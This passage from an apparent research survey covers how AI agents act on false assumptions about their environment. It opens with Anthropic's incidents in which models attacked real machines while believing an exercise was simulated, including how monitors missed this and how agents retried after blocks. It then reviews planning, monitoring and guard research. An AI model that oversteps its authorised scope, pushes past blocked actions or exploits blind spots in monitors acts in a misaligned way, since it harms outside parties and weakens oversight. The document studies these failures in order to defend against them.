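Anthropic also tested which of its existing monitors would have caught the three incidents it analysed in depth. One monitor was a language model that reads transcripts after the fact and looks for sabotage and unusually reckless actions. It flagged only about 1% of actions in the Mythos 5 transcript, so it would probably have missed the incident. It treated the actions as permitted because Mythos 5 repeatedly stated that everything was simulated. When the researchers removed the reasoning and left only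 the user's messages, the tool calls and their results, the monitor flagged about 50% of actions.

Reading an agent's reasoning can also help a monitor catch an incident. The monitor flagged the research model's transcript only because the model had noticed the harm and written about it. It flagged nothing when given only the tool calls and results, possibly because they didn't make it clear that anyone had been harmed. Anthropic could run the monitor twice, with and without the reasoning, and investigate if either version raises an alarm. That would have caught both incidents, but it would also produce more false alarms.

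Another monitor, part of the auto mode setting in Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, works as a commit guard, which checks actions just before they take effect. It would have denied 66% of the actions by Mythos 5, 55% of those by Opus 4.7 and only 7% of those by the research model. It was instructed to allow the intended activities of a capture-the-flag exercise, and the research model's attack looked much like them. The monitor had the same problem as the model, because the actions alone don't show whether an attack is part of an exercise. That depends on who owns the machine.

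Anthropic's filters against hacking would have blocked all three incidents. They triggered on the description of the exercise, before the models had done anything, so the false assumption played no part. A filter that stops every hacking exercise can't detect whether one is really isolated from the internet, and evaluators have to switch it off to run the exercise.

### Evidence from outside the agent

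The best evidence about whether a network is sealed comes from testing it. Before the exercise, evaluators can send a request from inside the environment to a server they own on the public internet. If the server's log records the request, the environment isn't sealed, however convincing a simulation the agent might imagine. If the log doesn't record it, a path that the test didn't use may still be open.

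A test for internet access could easily check the wrong path. Opus 4.7's machine had direct internet access, so one request from it would have exposed the problem. But the research model got out through its target machines, and Mythos 5 through access details it found during the task. In both cases, a request sent only from the machine where the agent starts might have failed, and the evaluators might have taken this as proof that the environment was sealed. As with Gupta's folder, the check has to cover the condition that matters, which here is whether anything the agent can get into has a route outside. Anthropic now recommends that evaluators verify the configuration before every evaluation, have the model itself try to escape under close supervision, and monitor network traffic throughout the run, which would detect a path that opens later.

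The agent carrying out the plan should not be the only judge of this evidence. A separate instance of the same model read the same outputs very differently, so the history of the task impaired the agent's judgement more than any lack of ability did. The judge should receive the raw outputs before the agent's interpretation of them, and it needs a list of the systems the agent may access. If the list gives permitted addresses, an ordinary program could check each connection against it without having to decide whether the internet is real. Anthropic recommends giving the monitor the scope of the exercise, but in these four incidents nobody had stated that scope.

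Anthropic also changed how it phrases limits. "You do not have internet access" is an environmental assumption that a misconfiguration can make false, and the model may then use it to explain away what it sees. "You should not access the internet" is a requirement on the agent that applies whether or not the network is open. Instructions are still only partial protection, because models in Anthropic's stress tests sometimes reframed an explicit prohibition, for example by arguing that publishing a package in a registry isn't really attacking the registry.

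### When the assumption fails

When a monitor detects a false assumption, it has to change what the agent can do, for instance by cutting off the network. Mythos 5 often wrote that its target might be real but proceeded at the same rate. A warning that only adds text to the agent's context may therefore change only its reasoning, and even an effective reminder becomes much less effective after a single turn.

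Blocking one action may not be enough. When auto mode denied an action in the resampling tests, Mythos 5 often tried a similar one. When the researchers gave the research model unambiguous evidence that the internet was real, it never attacked the real targets, but it always began searching for other targets that might be simulated. Anthropic's newer monitor therefore blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person when an agent tries to escape or unexpectedly reaches the internet. In Anthropic's tests, it reliably caught the behaviours seen in the incidents. AISI made similar changes after its own incident. In *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), AISI lists tighter controls on internet access and real-time monitoring, and argues that an environment must prevent harm whether or not the models behave as expected.

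A monitor that can return "undecided" also needs a rule for what the agent does next. Mythos 5 in effect treated doubt about whether its surroundings were real as permission to continue. If an action could harm outsiders and can't be undone, the agent should treat "undecided" the same as "has failed" and wait until somebody settles the question.

The agent also needs a working way to stop. In one experiment, the researchers told the research model that it could end the task without penalty if a fault in the environment had made the task impossible. In every continuation, it then gave up within four turns of discovering that its target was down, long before it would have attacked anyone. The early version of Opus 4.6 tried to abandon its task eight times, but a misconfiguration had disabled the command for doing so. The evaluators had assumed that this part of the environment worked.

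## Extracting the assumptions in an agent's plan

A monitor needs a stated condition to watch, and agents seldom state any. Gemini CLI never wrote that its new folder had to be on the desktop, and nothing in the Claude models' prompts limited them to machines that belonged to the exercise. The planning programs of the early 1970s were far less capable, but they necessarily produced a list of the conditions each plan depended on.

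### Plans that come with their conditions

One of these programs, STRIPS, made plans for a mobile robot at the Stanford Research Institute. *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans* (Fikes, Hart and Nilsson, 1972) explains that STRIPS describes each action by its precondition, the facts it makes true and the facts it makes false. To go through a door, for example, the robot must be in one of the two rooms that the door connects. Afterwards it is in the other room and no longer in the first.

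Suppose the robot is in room 1 and has to fetch a box from room 2. STRIPS finds a plan with two steps: go through the door into room 2, then push the box back through the same door. To find this plan, STRIPS has to prove that each precondition will hold when the robot needs it, and it saves the facts that it used in the proofs. In simplified form, they are:

| When | What must be true | What makes it true |
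|---|---|---|
| Before step 1 | The robot is in room 1 | The starting state |
| Before steps 1 and 2 | The door connects the rooms | The starting state |
| Before step 2 | The robot is in room 2 | Step 1 |
| Before step 2 | The box is in room 2 | The starting state |
| At the end | The box is in room 1 | Step 2 |

Fikes and colleagues arrange these facts in a grid they call a triangle table, with a column for each step. A fact's column shows which step made it true, and its row shows which later step needs it. Planning researchers call such a connection a causal link. An engineer can use it to work out what to watch and for how long. For instance, the box has to stay in room 2 from the start until the robot pushes it. This assumption fits the non-persistence pattern from the runway section, but the engineer can read it from the table without having to think of applying that pattern.

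A second program, PLANEX, uses the table while the robot carries out the plan. *Monitored Execution of Robot Plans Produced by STRIPS* (Fikes, 1971) describes its first version. After each action, PLANEX works backwards from the goal to find the latest point in the plan from which the remaining steps would still work. If somebody has already moved the box into room 1, the robot stops. If the robot failed to get through the door, it is still in room 1, so it tries again. If the box is now in a third room that has no door to room 1, no point in the plan fits, and STRIPS makes a new plan.

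Causal links cover the steps of a plan, but a planner also has reasons for preferring one plan to another. In *Rationale-Based Monitoring for Planning in Dynamic Environments*, Veloso, Pollack and Cox (1998) generate monitors for these reasons as well. In their example, a helicopter can land only in clear weather, and the planner chooses Pittsburgh because the weather is bad in Washington, its first choice. If fog then covers Pittsburgh, the plan fails. If the weather clears in Washington, the plan still works, but the reason for choosing Pittsburgh is gone, so the planner may reconsider.

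Veloso and colleagues also monitor conditions that contain the word "all". If the plan is to load all the packages in Pittsburgh, a new package makes the plan incomplete. They had not yet worked out how a planner should decide whether a change deserves a response. *Approximately Optimal Monitoring of Plan Preconditions* explains that this decision matters because monitoring uses resources and a failed condition may become true again by itself. For example, a traffic jam that blocks a route now may clear before a driver who is hours away gets there.

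These lists are only as complete as the descriptions of the actions, which people write. For example, the description of going through a door doesn't require the door to be unlocked. If the door is locked, PLANEX can still detect the problem, but only after the robot has tried to go through and hasn't ended up in the next room.

A language model has no such descriptions to plan from. If someone had written them for the two commands that Gemini CLI used, "the folder exists" would have been an effect of `mkdir` and a precondition of `move`. That causal link would have shown the need to check for the folder after `mkdir` and before `move`. Someone would still have had to choose a check that didn't repeat the mistake in the path.

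### Finding assumptions in a model's reasoning

Unlike a planner, a language model writes out its reasoning in ordinary English before it acts. Seo, Lim and colleagues (2026) noticed in *From Assumptions to Actions* that this reasoning contains assumptions about the environment, but that the model tends to mention each one only to support a single action. For example, it may suggest checking the bathroom cabinet because "you might find something useful here" without ever comparing this guess with the guesses behind its other options.

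Their system, Planner-Composer-Evaluator (PCE), makes the comparison explicit. It works in simulated homes, where two agents search for objects and bring them to one place. Each agent sees only its surroundings, and a message to the other agent takes time that it could have spent searching. Before every action, the agent prompts a language model in three roles:

- The **Planner** receives the goal, the progress so far, recent messages and actions, and a list of possible next actions. It proposes one and gives its reasoning.
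- The **Composer** turns this reasoning into a decision tree. At each fork, an assumption is either true or false, and each path ends in one action. The Composer starts with the assumptions that are most uncertain and make the most difference to the choice of action, and stops after three forks. If the reasoning contains too few suitable assumptions, it adds its own.
- The **Evaluator** scores each path. It estimates the likelihood L that the assumptions along the path are correct and the gain G from the action if they are. The cost C depends on the walking distance or the length of the message. With the default settings, the score is U = L × G − C, and the agent takes the action with the highest score.

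In one of the paper's examples, an agent is looking for food, including a cupcake. The first fork is whether the food is in the living room. If it is, the agent should explore that room. If it isn't, the Composer adds an assumption of its own, that the other agent, Bob, may know where the cupcake is, and the matching action is to ask him. The numbers and the last row below are invented to show how the scoring works:

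| Assumptions | Action | L | G | C | U |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The food is in the living room | Explore the living room | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.20 |
| It isn't, but Bob knows where it is | Ask Bob | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.22 |
| It isn't, and Bob doesn't know | Check the bathroom cabinet | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | −0.20 |

The food is most likely in the living room, but the agent asks Bob because sending a message takes little effort. It then builds a new tree from his answer.

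This formula would be dangerous for an agent that can delete files. If the assumptions behind an action are false, the Evaluator counts the gain as zero, never as a loss. That is reasonable in a simulated home, where a wrong guess wastes a few steps. Suppose instead that an agent is 98% sure a backup works and wants to delete the originals to free some disk space. With a gain of 1 and a cost term near zero, the deletion scores about 0.98. If losing the files is 100 times as bad as the extra space is good, the expected value is 0.98 − 0.02 × 100 = −1.02, and the agent should leave the files alone.

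### Results in the simulated homes

Seo and colleagues compared PCE with four earlier systems whose agents rely more on talking to each other. They ran every system with three fairly small language models and used two benchmarks. C-WAH has 10 household tasks, such as preparing afternoon tea, and measures how many steps the agents need. TDW-MAT has 24 tasks with 10 objects each, and measures the share of objects the agents deliver in time.

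| Model | C-WAH steps, PCE | C-WAH steps, best rival | TDW-MAT objects, PCE | TDW-MAT objects, best rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 42.8 | 46.8 | 87.5% | 81.3% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 49.6 | 53.9 | 81.3% | 73.3% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 59.2 | 62.6 | 70.8% | 67.5% |

PCE came first in all six comparisons, but on C-WAH it led the best rival, an earlier system from the same group called REVECA, by only 5% to 9%. Its lead over the others was larger, usually between 20% and 30%. PCE's agents sent far fewer messages than REVECA's. With GPT-4o mini, they averaged 1.7 per task, compared with 6 for REVECA's. PCE did not save much computation, though, and used the fewest tokens in only one of the six comparisons.

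Most of these differences reflect how often the agents talk. The test that isolates explicit assumptions is the one in which the researchers removed parts of PCE, using GPT-4o mini on C-WAH:

| Version | Steps | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Full PCE | 42.8 | 44,354 |
| Planner alone | 46.7 | 26,679 |
| Without the Composer | 46.8 | 33,348 |
| Without the Evaluator | 47.3 | 44,720 |
| Without the Planner | 56.5 | 139,919 |

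The Planner alone did about as well as REVECA. Adding just one of the other two modules didn't help. Adding both saved about four steps, or 8%, but used 66% more tokens. So listing assumptions was useful only when the system also weighed them against each other. The tree without the Planner's reasoning performed worst, which suggests that the reasoning contains information the Composer can't easily produce from the situation alone. PCE remained faster than the Planner alone at every size of Gemma and every reasoning setting of GPT-OSS, so larger models and more reasoning did not make it redundant.

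PCE's advantage depends on its settings. The researchers tried 12 variants, changing one setting at a time, and five were slower than the Planner alone. Halving the weight on cost raised the average from 42.8 steps to 58.7. They ran these trials on the same benchmark as the main comparison, so part of PCE's lead there may come from well-chosen settings. The TDW-MAT result is less open to this concern, because PCE led there with the same default settings.

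Twelve people also worked with the agent on C-WAH tasks, comparing PCE with a version that never sent messages and one that sent a message before every physical action. PCE got the highest average ratings on all four questions. Its lead was statistically significant over the silent version for trust and for doing what the participant intended, and over the constant-message version for usefulness and efficiency. Participants said that constant messages interrupted their work. The study supports PCE's timing of messages, but nobody worked with the Planner alone, so it doesn't show whether people benefit from the decision tree.

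### Assumptions that the model never voices

PCE can weigh an assumption only if it appears in the Planner's reasoning or the Composer generates it. Seo and colleagues had experts judge the assumptions in the trees. The experts accepted 80.6% of them, and still accepted 76.7% when the Planner's reasoning was vague. These figures measure precision, but the researchers did not measure recall, so we don't know how many important assumptions were missing from the trees.

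The Composer sometimes adds an assumption that the Planner missed. In one case, the Planner proposed walking to a distant kitchen because kitchens contain food. The Composer added the possibility that Bob had already emptied the kitchen, and the agent delivered the object it was holding instead. However, the Composer is allowed to add assumptions only about things that the context already mentions. That covers most of what can go wrong in a simulated home, where the main unknowns are where the objects are and what Bob is doing. But Gemini CLI depended on how two programs passed a backslash to each other, which its context probably never mentioned.

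Stated assumptions can also cause problems if the Evaluator misjudges them. Its likelihood scores differed from the experts' by an average of 0.91 points on a scale from 1 to 5. This is only a modest improvement on an Evaluator that always answered 3, which would have been off by 1.2 points on average if the experts had used all five scores equally often. Paths that contained an invalid assumption received lower final scores, averaging 2.5 versus 3.6 for the rest, which limits the damage from these misjudgments.

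Mythos 5 would have been a harder case for PCE, because it judged its false assumption that it was in a simulation to be very likely. An Evaluator that read the same history might well have agreed. PCE still has an advantage, because it chooses actions using the scores, so lowering an assumption's likelihood makes the agent less likely to choose the action that depends on it. When Anthropic's researchers changed what Mythos 5 believed about its target, its actions often stayed the same.

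### Failures as evidence of assumptions

An engineer can find unstated assumptions by making the system fail, since a failure doesn't depend on what the model wrote. *From Failure to Alignment* develops this idea in a framework called REAL, which treats each failure as a counterexample to the satisfaction argument. The engineer varies the environment in a simulator, keeps the failures that occur in conditions the system should handle, and groups them into obstacles.

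The example is a car with two components. A machine-learning model detects pedestrians in camera images, and an ordinary program brakes when the model is confident enough. In the goal model, the detector is responsible for the goal that the car always detects pedestrians, and this goal depends on the assumption that pedestrians are visible. The researchers tested the car in a driving simulator, changing one or two factors at a time:

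- **Size.** The car detected adults fairly reliably but consistently failed to detect children with enough confidence to brake.
- **Distance and direction.** It failed at short distances, including once with an adult, possibly because of a cluttered background.
- **Clothing.** It braked late for at least one adult in bright clothes.
- **Fog.** With the fog set to 50%, it missed every child and sometimes detected adults late.

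The researchers grouped these failures into three obstacles: the pedestrian is too small in the image, doesn't stand out from the background, or is hard to see in bad weather. In fog, the assumption that pedestrians are visible is false. But when the detector misses a child whom a human driver could see on a clear day, the assumption holds in its ordinary sense and the detector is at fault. An engineer who had written only "pedestrians are visible" would have missed that the detector needed something more specific.

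The remedies resemble those for the ambulance service. In the scenarios that had failed, further training on 1,000 images of children cut collisions from 100% to zero in normal weather, and the car also began to brake successfully in fog. Training on only 50 examples of failures had almost no effect. Without retraining, the researchers could also make the car brake gently at 30% confidence and fully above 85%, which reduced collisions with children to 2 in 25 runs. Finally, they weakened the goal by stating the visibility limits within which the car is guaranteed to stop.

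A larger detector was more accurate, but the car still braked too late at short distances. The paper attributes this to the extra computing time, which rose from 5.6 to 7.2 milliseconds per image. At 50 km/h, a car travels only about 2 centimetres in the extra 1.6 milliseconds, so there was probably another cause. A weakness of working from failures is that an engineer can attribute a failure to the wrong obstacle, as Gupta probably did.

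The tests were small, with five runs in fog for each type of pedestrian before the researchers applied the remedies. The researchers acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of REAL from the effect of well-known techniques such as retraining. They had no comparison group, involved no outside engineers or road users, and grouped the failures mostly by hand.

REAL's developers leave language models to future work, but the procedure would suit an agent that moves files. An engineer could vary the shell, the folder's name, how the agent reaches the project folder and whether the destination exists, then run the same request in each combination on a disposable computer. Files on the wrong drive would reveal a false assumption that the agent had never mentioned. The engineer would still have to think of varying the shell, because REAL explores only the factors that somebody has listed. Its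 developers don't claim that the results are complete beyond those factors.

### Checking after every action

REAL looks for assumptions before an agent starts its work. Park (2026) argues in *Agentic Problem Frames* that engineers can't settle the satisfaction argument in advance, because an agent has no specification until somebody gives it a task. Park replaces the single proof with a loop in which the agent uses documents and past experience to turn a vague request into a specification, acts on it, verifies what happened, and adds the verified result to its knowledge before the next round.

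Suppose an employee writes "Prepare for my business trip to Busan next week." The agent looks up the company's travel rules, the employee's meetings and the hotels they liked before. It makes provisional bookings, then watches the employee's mailbox for the tickets and asks the employee to approve the itinerary. Park distinguishes these two checks. The ticket confirms that the airline accepted the booking, while the approval confirms that the booking is what the employee wanted, which the agent couldn't learn from the airline.

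Both checks address an assumption agents constantly make, that a successful call means a successful result. With the emailed report, a reply from the client would serve the same purpose as the ticket. Park also borrows Jackson's distinction between parts of the environment that respond predictably to commands, such as a booking system, and people, who are "biddable", meaning they can refuse. The agent therefore has to make proposals to people and wait for an answer.

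Park writes the new satisfaction argument as a limit:

lim (t → T) {Sₜ, Kₜ₊₁} ⊢ R

In Park's formula, the current specification and the knowledge gained from it come to entail the requirement as the number of rounds t approaches T, the end of the task. The formula doesn't prove that the agent will reach this entailment, although Park presents it as proof. An entailment either holds or doesn't, and Park defines no measure of how close the agent is to it. More knowledge doesn't guarantee progress either, because verified facts can go out of date.

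The order of the steps is a more practical problem. The agent acts first and verifies afterwards, which is fine for a provisional booking because it can be cancelled. In Park's other example, an agent stops an overheating machine, confirms from a sensor that the motor is at rest, and only then reports to a manager. Acting first makes sense there because stopping is the safe choice. But for a step such as deleting a home directory, the agent has to verify before it acts, because afterwards it would discover a false assumption too late.

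PLANEX also checked the result of every action, so the loop is not new. Park adds a way to run it without formal descriptions. A written job description for the agent states the goal, the systems it may touch, what it must not do and what counts as evidence of success. Whether an agent can apply such a document reliably has yet to be tested. Park's two cases are designs, and the paper ends with a call for partners to test them.

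### Whether goal models fit language-model agents

In *4D-ARE*, Yu and Zhao (2026) doubt that engineers can reuse the older methods unchanged. They developed an agent for bank managers who want to know why a region is missing its targets. They mainly object that KAOS and similar methods assume consistent behaviour, whereas a language model can respond differently to the same request. They also argue that these methods treat obstacles as exceptions, although an agent needs prohibitions above all, and that they produce specifications for code when an agent needs a prompt.

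Yu and Zhao's criticism about consistency mostly misdescribes goal models. The London Ambulance Service analysis assigned goals to fallible ambulance crews, and Cailliau and van Lamsweerde gave each obstacle a rate. REAL assigns a goal to a detector that often fails. KAOS calls every component an "agent", including people, which may have led Yu and Zhao to think only of software.

However, a programmer can make the runway software meet its requirement, while no prompt can guarantee that an agent always adds a backslash to the folder's name. Engineers can account for this in a goal model by treating the agent like an ambulance crew, whose expected behaviour is an assumption that may fail. They should assign any requirement that must never fail to a component that a programmer controls, such as the file-moving tool suggested for Gemini CLI.

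Yu and Zhao are partly right about prohibitions. Goal models can already express them, as in the rule that the reversers stay locked in flight. But designers do need to state such limits, and Anthropic's prompt did not. In Yu and Zhao's pilot, an agent without explicit limits suggested reassigning underperforming staff, which the bank's policy did not allow it to do.

Yu and Zhao replace obstacles with prohibitions, which leaves out failures in the environment. An agent can obey "Never fabricate data" and still report last month's figures from a stale database as current. Their specification does state how often each data source is updated and tells the agent to mention how recent its data are. That deals with stale data if the updates arrive on schedule, but their method has no step for working out what happens when they don't.

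Their last point, that an agent needs a prompt, is true but incomplete. Engineers using KAOS already assign some goals to people, who need training and written procedures instead of code. Some of an agent's requirements belong in a prompt, but others belong in its account permissions or in a monitor, because the effect of an instruction can fade, as it did with Mythos 5.

The greatest difficulty with goal models, which Yu and Zhao don't raise, is that an engineer splits a goal according to how the system will achieve it, but an agent chooses its steps during the task. One answer is to analyse the tools instead of the plans. Somebody could write down once what `move` needs and what it changes, as STRIPS does for pushing a box, and those conditions would apply to every plan that uses the command. This works best for a small set of tools. An agent with a terminal can use too many commands for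 anyone to describe them all, although describing a few destructive ones would cover much of the risk.

### What researchers have tested

The four recent proposals rest on very different amounts of evidence:

| Proposal | Evidence so far | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| PCE (Seo and colleagues) | Two simulated benchmarks, three models, tests without individual modules, 12 participants | No actions that could do lasting harm |
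| REAL (*From Failure to Alignment*) | One simulated braking system, before and after several remedies | No comparison with another method, and no language models |
| Agentic Problem Frames (Park) | Two designs on paper | No experiment |
| 4D-ARE (Yu and Zhao) | A pilot at one bank and 20 invented questions | A single person scored the answers |

Yu and Zhao describe their results as preliminary. On the 20 questions, forbidden statements fell from 2.1 to 0.1 per answer, and topics covered rose from 1.2 to 3.8 out of four. Since the new prompt told the agent to cover those four topics, the second result mainly shows that it followed the prompt. They also limit their method to agents that advise people, excluding those that act on their own, so the pilot can't show how to specify an agent like Gemini CLI.

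None of the four measured how many of a plan's assumptions it missed. Researchers could use classical planning to measure this on a small scale. They could write STRIPS-style descriptions for a simulated home, have a planner solve a task, and read off every condition and causal link. They could then give the same plan to a language model, ask what the plan depends on, and count how many of those conditions the model lists. The planner's list would omit locked doors unless the descriptions included them, so a model that mentioned a locked door should get credit.

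## Checking assumptions before an agent acts

Listing a plan's assumptions is only useful if something checks them before the agent acts. The agent can check them itself, by looking things up or asking the user, or a separate program can inspect each action just before it takes effect. In recent experiments, agents often acted on an assumption that their own search results contradicted, and separate programs often blocked safe actions.

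### When an agent may act

Suppose a user asks an agent to "cancel the flight reservation for Sophia Silva". By saying "the", the user implies that exactly one reservation matches. Linguists call this a presupposition, and here it is also an environmental assumption that enters the plan through the user's wording. The agent's search returns one reservation but reports two matches. If the agent cancels that reservation, it may cancel a different Sophia Silva's flight.

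*What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to define when an act is licensed, meaning that the agent may go ahead. In conversation, people usually accept a presupposition "provided that nobody objects", as the philosopher David Lewis put it, and for an agent the objection can come from a tool result.

The definition uses sets of possible situations. The agent's evidence, σ, is the set of situations that could have produced what it has observed. A claim, φ, is the set of situations in which the claim is true. Here φ contains the situations with exactly one matching reservation. There are three possibilities:

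- **σ ⊆ φ:** the claim is true in every situation that fits the evidence. This is the case if a search that lists all matches returns one.
- **σ ∩ φ = ∅:** the evidence refutes the claim, as a count of two does.
- **Neither:** the claim is open. A search that only ever returns the first match leaves it open, because the result looks the same whether one reservation fits or five.

An act is licensed if every claim behind it meets at least one of these conditions before the user loses the chance to object:

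1. **Settled.** The evidence shows that the claim is true (σ ⊆ φ).
2. **Resolved.** The agent has asked the user, who has said which reservation to cancel or has explicitly approved the act as it stands.
3. **Disclosed.** The agent has told the user about the doubt while the act can still be undone. For example, it cancels one reservation, immediately mentions that a second one matches, and can still restore the first.

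This standard is strict because it ignores how likely the claim is to be true. An agent whose search returns only the first match would have to ask every time, even if almost no two customers share a name. That seems reasonable before an irreversible action, but it would be tiresome for routine ones.

### How often agents acted without a licence

Zhao and colleagues wrote 16 tasks like this one, in each of which the user requests one irreversible action. The agent could search, open a record and carry out the action, but it could not get an answer from the user, so if two records matched, any action was unlicensed. They tested 36 earlier models, with 80 runs per model in each condition, and three of the newest models available in October 2026 (Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 sol and GPT-6 astra).

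| What the search returned | Claim that one record fits | Earlier models acted | Newest models acted |
|---|---|---|---|
| The only matching record | Settled | 80% | 96–100% |
| The first of two, with no sign of the other | Open | 79% | 93–100% |
| The first of two, with a note that others may match | Open | 79% | 3–14% |
| The first of two, with a count of two | Refuted | 54% | 0% |
| Both records | Refuted | 20% | 0% |

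A count and a full list both refute the claim, yet the earlier models acted far more often after a count than after a list. Most of them could report the count correctly when asked separately. Like Mythos 5 when it wrote that its target might be real, they had the relevant fact but didn't use it. When the agent opened the second record, the run rarely ended in an unlicensed act, but about three quarters of the other runs did. The agents chose whether to open it, so this comparison doesn't prove that looking made them stop. But when the researchers raised the reasoning effort of one model, gpt-oss-120b, the share of runs in which it opened the second record rose from under 10% to over 90%, and it acted in under 5%.

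When the search's count showed a second record, the newest models always opened it and then never acted. When nothing pointed to a second record, they acted almost every time. Better reasoning can't solve this. Zhao and colleagues prove that if every lookup returns the same results whether one record matches or two, any agent that hasn't asked the user will act equally often in both cases. Prompts have the same limit. When the search gave a count, telling the earlier models to do only what the user's words authorise cut the rate at which they acted from 54% to 9%. But when the search returned only the first match, the instruction reduced acting about as much with one matching record as with two.

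**Claims stated by the user.** In other tasks, the user asked the agent to delete a folder and added "It is empty", but the folder's record showed one item. The 27 models that reliably acted when the claim was true still deleted the folder, or did something similar, in 28% of runs when it was false, compared with 67% when the user left the claim out. Stating the assumption apparently gave the agents something to compare with the record. But when users asked about a reservation and added that there was only one, agents were more likely to act after a count showed two. Among the 18 models that reliably acted on a single match, the rate rose from 65% to 78%. Zhao and colleagues suggest that these models check claims about the record they are about to change, but accept claims about other records without checking.

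The researchers also added a second customer with the same name and postal code to a standard benchmark of online shop tasks. The benchmark's search returns only the first match. When that was the wrong customer, 13 earlier models changed the wrong account in about a quarter of conversations, and two of the newest models did so in about a fifth. Returning both customers reduced these errors, but agents then often revealed one customer's data to the other. The search that worked best returned nothing until the user gave a matching street address. With it, agents never changed the wrong account and completed 66.5% of tasks, compared with 66.0% when only one customer had that name and postal code. This works only if the user knows the address and gives it truthfully.

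Zhao and colleagues also examined the code of real search tools. About two in five of those that limit the number of results don't indicate that more exist. But nearly all of these return at least ten results, so they would show both Sophia Silvas.

### Planning on observed facts or on guesses

Looking things up takes time, so an agent may do better to guess and correct itself later. *Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) measured this trade-off in 100 simulated nine-room buildings. The agent knows which room contains a coin, but not how the rooms connect. A "conservative" planner uses only connections it has observed and plans as far as the next unexplored room. An "aggressive" planner guesses the missing connections, plans the whole route and replans when a move fails. In a third version, the aggressive planner also receives statistics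 about the layouts, for example that room 2 is east of room 1 in 86% of the buildings.

Averaged over three models, the results per building were:

| Planner | Failed attempts | Calls to the language model |
|---|---|---|
| Observed facts only | 0.04 | 4.4 |
| Guesses | 2.8 | 3.8 |
| Guesses based on statistics | 1.5 | 2.5 |

All three planners found the coin almost every time. Guesses made without statistics often failed and saved few calls, while guessing with statistics took about 40% fewer calls than planning on observed facts. Huang and colleagues therefore recommend guessing when the agent has reliable background knowledge and failures have minor consequences, as in browsing a familiar website, and planning on observed facts for a laboratory procedure.

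In these simulations, a failed move leaves the agent where it was. On a real computer, a command based on a wrong guess may succeed but do something the agent didn't intend, as Gemini CLI's file move did. In one of the paper's compromises, the agent guesses first and switches to observed facts after several failures. This is unsuitable for irreversible actions, because the first failure may do too much damage.

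The statistics were accurate, since the researchers calculated them from the same 100 buildings. They did not test misleading statistics, but the models' behavior suggests that these would cause trouble. When the models wrote a formal description of the building for a separate planning program, they treated likely connections almost as facts. Gemini-3-Flash sometimes put back a likely connection that it had already found to be missing.

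Observed facts can stop being true. With the separate planning program, DeepSeek-Flash failed 1.6 times per building even when it used only observed facts, almost always because it had left its old location in the description after moving.

### Guards that react to changes

A commit guard can catch outdated facts by checking the environment just before an action takes effect. But many changes are harmless, and a guard that reacts to them blocks safe actions. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens.

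In one of their examples, an agent reads that a snapshot of some data has passed validation, and decides to promote it, which puts it into use. Another program then changes something before the agent's command takes effect. The researchers compared three guards:

- The **epoch guard** stops the action if anything in the system has changed.
- The **version guard** stops it if the snapshot's record has a new version number.
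- The **predicate guard** rechecks the conditions for promotion: the snapshot has passed validation and isn't yet promoted, its data are intact, and policy allows the promotion.

| Change | Epoch guard | Version guard | Predicate guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| The snapshot fails validation | Stops | Stops | Stops |
| An audit number in its record changes | Stops | Stops | Allows |
| Another program writes a note elsewhere | Stops | Allows | Allows |

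Zheng and colleagues first used a simulator with 16 operations, such as restarting a job, deleting a file or granting someone access. Three small language models proposed 3,456 actions, and they replayed each action under every guard. They then implemented the same operations in PostgreSQL, a widely used database, and timed the other program's change to occur at the worst moment. A separate program checked what was actually written.

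Without a guard, 45.5% of the scripted actions in PostgreSQL were unsafe. Each of the three guards reduced this to zero. But across 1,600 harmless changes, the epoch guard stopped the action every time, the version guard stopped it 80% of the time, and the predicate guard never stopped it.

The 80% reflects the test's design. Of the harmless changes, 1,280 affected the record the agent was using, and the version guard stopped the action every time. In practice, the rate depends on what other programs do. In another test, 16 programs made changes at random times. As the harmless share of these changes rose from 10% to 70%, the version guard's needless stops rose from 4.8% to 45.5% of all attempts.

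The predicate guard's perfect result depends on its list of conditions. When the researchers tested five hazards that weren't on the list, such as an approval that expires after the agent has read it, the predicate guard missed them all. The version guard caught three, including the expired approval, because those three changed the record's version number. A crude guard can therefore catch some hazards that nobody has listed, but it also stops many safe actions.

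### Written rules and predicted risks

Other monitors check whether an action is allowed or likely to lead to harm, rather than whether something has changed. Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, present a small language for writing such rules. Each rule specifies an event that triggers it, a condition to check and a response. In their example, a user asks an agent to transfer $100 to Bob, meaning the user's son. The rule is:

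- **Trigger:** the agent is about to transfer money.
- **Check:** the recipient is not a verified family member.
- **Response:** ask the user to confirm.

If the agent has picked a colleague called Bob, the user gets a chance to notice. Other responses are to stop the agent, run a prepared action or have the language model reconsider.

In tests, AgentSpec prevented over 90% of unsafe code executions and all hazardous actions by simulated household robots, with delays of only milliseconds. But someone still has to foresee each danger. The rules that OpenAI's o1 model wrote for household robots had 96% precision but only 71% recall.

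ProbGuard, which shares some developers with AgentSpec, is designed to intervene earlier. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot that turns on the stove and then leaves to fetch a parcel. Neither step is dangerous alone, but the robot must not be away from a lit stove for more than ten minutes. A rule that checks only this limit detects the problem after the limit has passed.

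ProbGuard learns from earlier runs. It describes each moment by a few true-or-false conditions, such as whether the stove is on and whether the robot is in the kitchen, and counts how often one combination of conditions leads to another. In one example, the robot was in the kitchen with the stove off 184 times, and the stove was on at the next step in 31 of those cases, or 16.85%. ProbGuard uses these figures to calculate the probability that the robot will stay safe from its current state onwards. It intervenes if this probability falls below a chosen threshold.

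The threshold determines how cautious the monitor is. In simulated household tasks, the results were:

| Monitor | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stops the agent below a 50% probability of staying safe | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stops the agent below 90% | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warns the agent below 90% | 14.1% | 47.7% |

At the 90% threshold, stopping the agent prevented nearly all unsafe runs, but also most of the useful work. Warning the agent and letting it revise its plan preserved far more of the work, but allowed more unsafe runs. In simulated driving, ProbGuard raised no false alarms at a 30% threshold, but raised them in 75% of safe cases at 50% and in all safe cases at 70%.

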